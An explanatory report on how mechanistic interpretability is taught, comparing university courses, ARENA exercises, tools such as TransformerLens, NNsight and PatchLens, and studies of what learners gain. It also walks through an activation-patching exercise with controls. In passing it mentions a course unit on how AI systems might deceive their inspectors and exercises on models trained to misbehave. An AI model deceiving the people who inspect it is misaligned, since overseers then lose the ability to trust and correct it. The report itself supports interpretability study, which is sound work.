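### What each order emphasises

Students in the Neural Mechanics course can look inside a model almost immediately, because they can use the logit lens without training anything. They steer a model in week 2. They learn patching in week 5 and probes in week 6, so they meet patching's causal evidence before the weaker, correlational evidence from probes.

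Each team consists of a doctoral student from another field, at least one computer scientist and a mentor from David Bau's lab. The team picks a concept from that field, such as burden of proof in law, and applies each week's method to it. According to Northeastern University's *Week 0*, carefully checked negative results also count as success. Studying one concept all term makes it easy to notice when two methods give conflicting results. But teams have to pitch their concept in week 1, before they know what the methods can test.

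Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* starts with two methods that do not change the model's internal state, then moves on to causal theory. Students learn causal abstraction before causal mediation analysis, and they spend a whole session on designing counterfactuals, the changed inputs that a causal test needs. For the final project, groups of two or three re-implement a key figure from a published paper with a mentor's help. The grade depends on whether they replicated the figure and whether another student could follow the explanation.

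Beginners who reproduce a published figure can check their code against a known result. But someone else has already chosen the prompts, the baseline and the metric, so they get less practice designing experiments than students in Neural Mechanics.

The Berkeley group spends its first four weeks on the purposes of interpretability and its last two on how AI systems might deceive the people who inspect them. Its schedule contains only readings and discussion. Other courses follow the history of the field. One seminar in autumn 2025 covered salience maps, mediation analysis, the dispute over attention, probing, and circuits, in that order, so students read the main objections to attention and probes right after the methods themselves.

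An earlier class handbook, Bau Lab's *The Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks*, groups the material by what the reader wants to understand: representation, computation, learning or the world. Its student projects include one on GPT-2 and time series and one on removing personal information from language models. The *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models*, from the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, is much shorter and includes a "Beginner's Roadmap" for researchers who want to use the techniques in their own work.

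### Studying alone

ARENA also publishes its exercises for anyone to use. *New ARENA material* (2026) describes recently added sets, each of which takes one or two days. In one, students replicate the truth probes from *The Geometry of Truth*. In another, they write all the code for an attribution graph themselves, including the pruning, before they use a library. In a third, they work out why a steering experiment failed. The only prerequisite for every set is the chapter on building a transformer, so people can study the sets in almost any order.

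The ARENA programme used to recommend doing the exercises without AI assistance. *New ARENA material* now suggests that more people use language models to get through the material faster, and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

The ARENA programme prefers topics that researchers are actively working on. *How ARENA course material gets made* gives this as one reason the course had no exercises on causal tracing, despite that method's influence. This preference keeps the material current, but students can miss older experiments that researchers still debate.

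People who want short problems can try Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which offers a small trained network and a starter notebook most months. Solvers work out how the network does its task, such as counting the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is mostly missing from these courses. Neural Mechanics, CS 221M and the Berkeley group have no session on it. Stanford comes closest with readings on distributed alignment search, which also trains a few parameters around a frozen model. Students use LoRA adapters in the ARENA exercises, but mainly to study models that have learned to misbehave and to build a tool that answers questions about activations. They can therefore learn to use an adapter without learning the controls needed to draw conclusions about the original model, such as training the same adapter on a model with random weights.

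### One exercise from prompt to claim

*PatchLens* describes a browser tool that lets people without programming skills use the logit lens and activation patching. With some controls added, its main example makes a complete first exercise on Llama 3.1 70B:

1. Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" and write a second one that names the Eiffel Tower instead but is otherwise the same. Check that the model continues them with "Rome" and "Paris". Each answer should be a single token, and the prompts must not end in a space, because this changes which token comes next.
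2. Run the logit lens on both. At "Tower" in layer 20, it ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The activation therefore contains information related to the answer, but the model may not use it.
3. Copy this activation into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer, replacing the one at "um", the last of the four tokens that make up "Colosseum". The model now answers "Paris".

The student then needs two control patches, whose known results can reveal a mistake in the setup. Swapping the activation at "The" must change nothing, because that word comes before the landmark and its activation is identical in both runs. Swapping the last layer's activation at "of" must produce "Paris", because the model computes its prediction from that activation. The second control matters most when another patch has no effect. *PatchLens* points out that beginners can't tell a real null result from one caused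 by a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool.

The student can test the interpretation with other landmarks. If the activation carries the city, patching in the activation from "The Trevi Fountain is in the city of" should leave the answer at "Rome", and patching in the one from "The Brandenburg Gate is in the city of" should change it to "Berlin". If the Trevi Fountain activation also changes the answer, the swap itself is probably disrupting the model. The student should record the logits of all the candidate cities, since a patch can shift them substantially without changing the top answer.

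If the controls give the expected results, the student can claim that, in these prompts, the activation at the landmark's last token in layer 20 carries enough information to change which city the model names. The student would need to patch many layers and positions, using many more prompts, before claiming that the model stores the fact there, that other layers don't matter, or that the same position would matter for a landmark's architect.

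Controls get harder to design when several explanations fit the same data. Training material from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the indirect-object circuit as an example. The researchers knew that the S-inhibition heads influence where the name mover heads attend, but not how. The S-inhibition heads might pass on the name itself, its position in the sentence, its distance from the end, or the fact that it is the second name. In the original sentences, all of these cues identified the same word, so the researchers had to write new sentences in which the cues identified different words and repeat the patching.

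The same text recommends computing several metrics for each experiment, explaining what 0% and 100% mean for each, and reporting the standard deviation when the effect may be no larger than the noise.

### What the software makes easier

TransformerLens (2026) is a Python library that can run a model and return both its logits and its activations with a single command. In older versions, the developers had to fit every architecture into one common implementation. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models without this step.

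The change can confuse beginners. The old loader adjusted a model's weights by default, for example by merging parts of the normalisation into them, whereas the new one leaves them unchanged. According to TransformerLens, the two therefore give different activations and logits. The adjustments don't change the model's predictions, but a student who follows an older tutorial with the new loader may think the code is wrong. A compatibility mode restores the old activations and logits.

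NNsight, another library, makes it easier to change activations. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which setting three neurons of Llama 3.1 8B to a high value makes the model complete "The truth is the" with a word like "lie". This takes six lines of code in PyTorch, the standard framework, and three in NNsight. Users still need to know PyTorch, but they can write any experiment in NNsight that they could have written in PyTorch.

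The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large models such as Llama 3.1 405B loaded on shared machines, and users can run an NNsight experiment there by adding one setting. Its developers wanted to make research on capable models more common. Of the papers they surveyed from February 2023 onwards, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. NDIF also has a graphical teaching tool called Workbench, described in *NDIF*.

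Some models are too large even for these tools. *vLLM-Lens* presents a faster alternative for models with up to a trillion parameters, but it is less flexible than NNsight or TransformerLens unless users write extra code.

### Where teaching material simplifies

The courses generally teach the difference between observation and intervention well, though the details are sometimes less reliable. Northeastern University's *Tutorial* on probes warns repeatedly that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Interpretability* (Minneker, 2026) lists distinguishing the two kinds of evidence as one of five goals for a single lecture.

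Hewitt and Liang's control task assigns a random tag to each word. In the tutorial's version, students train a probe on one real property, such as past tense, and check that it does no better than chance on another, such as negation. This can reveal that the two properties are correlated in the data, but not that the probe has memorised words, because a probe that had memorised every past-tense verb would still score about 50% on negation.

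The tutorial has a separate test in which students shuffle the labels of the training examples. If each example's label is independent of the others, no probe can beat chance on new examples, so the test only detects memorisation of individual examples. Hewitt and Liang give each word the same random tag in every sentence, so their test also detects a probe that memorises words.

The tutorial also describes the evidence from learned masks as correlational, but switching components off with a mask is an intervention. The more serious problem with this evidence is that training the mask may teach the network the task.

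Another simplification is the claim in *Week 0* that causal tracing established that factual knowledge has "a discernible address inside the network". Tracing only shows which activations carry a fact during a run. The readings for the week on patching don't include the paper by Hase and colleagues, which undermined the usual argument that a fact is stored in a particular layer.

### A workshop for philosophers

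*PatchLens* describes teaching the logit lens, before the tool was built, to 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students worked through a programming notebook with Llama 3.1 8B and then explored questions of their own. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting.

One student was looking for gender stereotypes and wrote the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly before the model predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". But the student didn't know how to get from this to a general conclusion about the model. Another student made so many variations of a prompt that there were too many graphs to look at.

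The researchers conclude that the main obstacle was designing experiments, not the technique. The students had little trouble asking questions and writing single prompts, but struggled to plan and run a set of prompts that could support a general claim. Difficulty with the software may have contributed, because the students also had to read and combine Python functions. Ten of the 13 students were at most slightly familiar with heatmaps, the usual way to display logit lens results, and many were surprised that a model predicts a next token at every position in the prompt.

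Most felt they had learned something about how models produce text. Some, who had been the most confident at the start, became less confident that they could explain it.

### A comparison with 61 non-experts

The researchers then built the browser version. Ten other philosophy students tried it, and the nine who rated its usability gave it an average of 51.9 out of 100, below the usual benchmark of 68. After revising it, the researchers recruited people online who had no formal background in AI. The final analysis included 61 of them, 32 randomly assigned to *PatchLens* with a guided tutorial and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive diagram of GPT-2. Each session took about an hour.

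Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text. The *PatchLens* group got 7.44 right on average and the other group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers for the *PatchLens* group to 0.34 more, so the result is inconclusive, although a substantial advantage for *PatchLens* is unlikely. The study could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.2 questions.

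The gap also depends on which questions and participants are counted. Without one question that used the word "weights", which only Transformer Explainer had taught, the gap shrinks to 0.91. Including six people whom the researchers had excluded, mostly for changing their answers to qualify for the study, shrinks it to 0.54.

The test could cover only what both tools taught, so it had no questions about the logit lens or patching. It doesn't show whether the *PatchLens* group could interpret a patch correctly. At least one participant spent a long time on patching and doubted that it had ever worked.

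The groups differed much more in what they tried. In the *PatchLens* group, 21 of 32 people wrote prompts from scratch, 78 in total. Only one of the 29 people in the other group did, and that person wrote a single prompt. Many of the prompts kept the form of a tutorial question but changed the content, as in "the capital of australia is".

The tools differed in how much they encouraged users to write their own prompts. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and each unit of its tutorial includes a suggestion to try a new one, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already loaded. The result is good evidence that this kind of tutorial gets people to write prompts, but not that they used those prompts to test hypotheses.

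*PatchLens* users also found the session somewhat less mentally demanding than Transformer Explainer users did, with median ratings of 7 and 8 out of 10. They complained more often about the controls (34% against 10%), while Transformer Explainer users complained more often about jargon and missing background knowledge (45% against 9%). The two groups rated their own understanding about equally, at 3.45 and 3.30 out of 5, but the *PatchLens* group answered 57% of the questions correctly and the Transformer Explainer group 67%.

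The researchers tested knowledge only once, right after the session, so the study doesn't show how much participants learned, whether they remembered it, or whether it changed how they use chatbots.

### Evidence on training researchers

There is even less evidence about people who want to do interpretability research themselves. The best figures come from ARENA, which asked participants to rate their own skills before and after the programme. In the summer 2026 group of 26, the average rating for mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.7 to 6.3 out of 10, and confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9. In the previous group of 29, the same ratings rose from 3.7 to 7.0 and from 4.2 to 8.7.

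There was no comparison group, and nobody tested whether participants could find a circuit or spot a flawed argument for one. Ratings can also change because people start to interpret the scale differently. In the summer group, a significant minority said afterwards that they had underestimated themselves at the start, which would make their gains look too large. Some reported getting through only about half of the interpretability material.

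Participants guessed that on their own they would have needed 2.4 weeks, instead of one, to learn the interpretability material to the same level. One participant thought the programme's main benefit was the structure and motivation to study the material at all, rather than speed.

*eDIF* (Schacht, 2025) reports a pilot study in which 16 researchers used a European counterpart of NDIF for experiments such as activation patching. The study evaluated the platform's performance, usability and scientific value, but not what its users learned.

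Northeastern University has invited students in Neural Mechanics to take part in a study of the course's learning outcomes, which may provide better evidence of what students learn. A convincing test would be to show students a patching result with a missing control and ask them what conclusions it supports. Popular courses could also run a randomised trial. Stanford's course had more than 200 applicants, far more than expected, so it could assign some places by lottery and give the same test to those who missed out.
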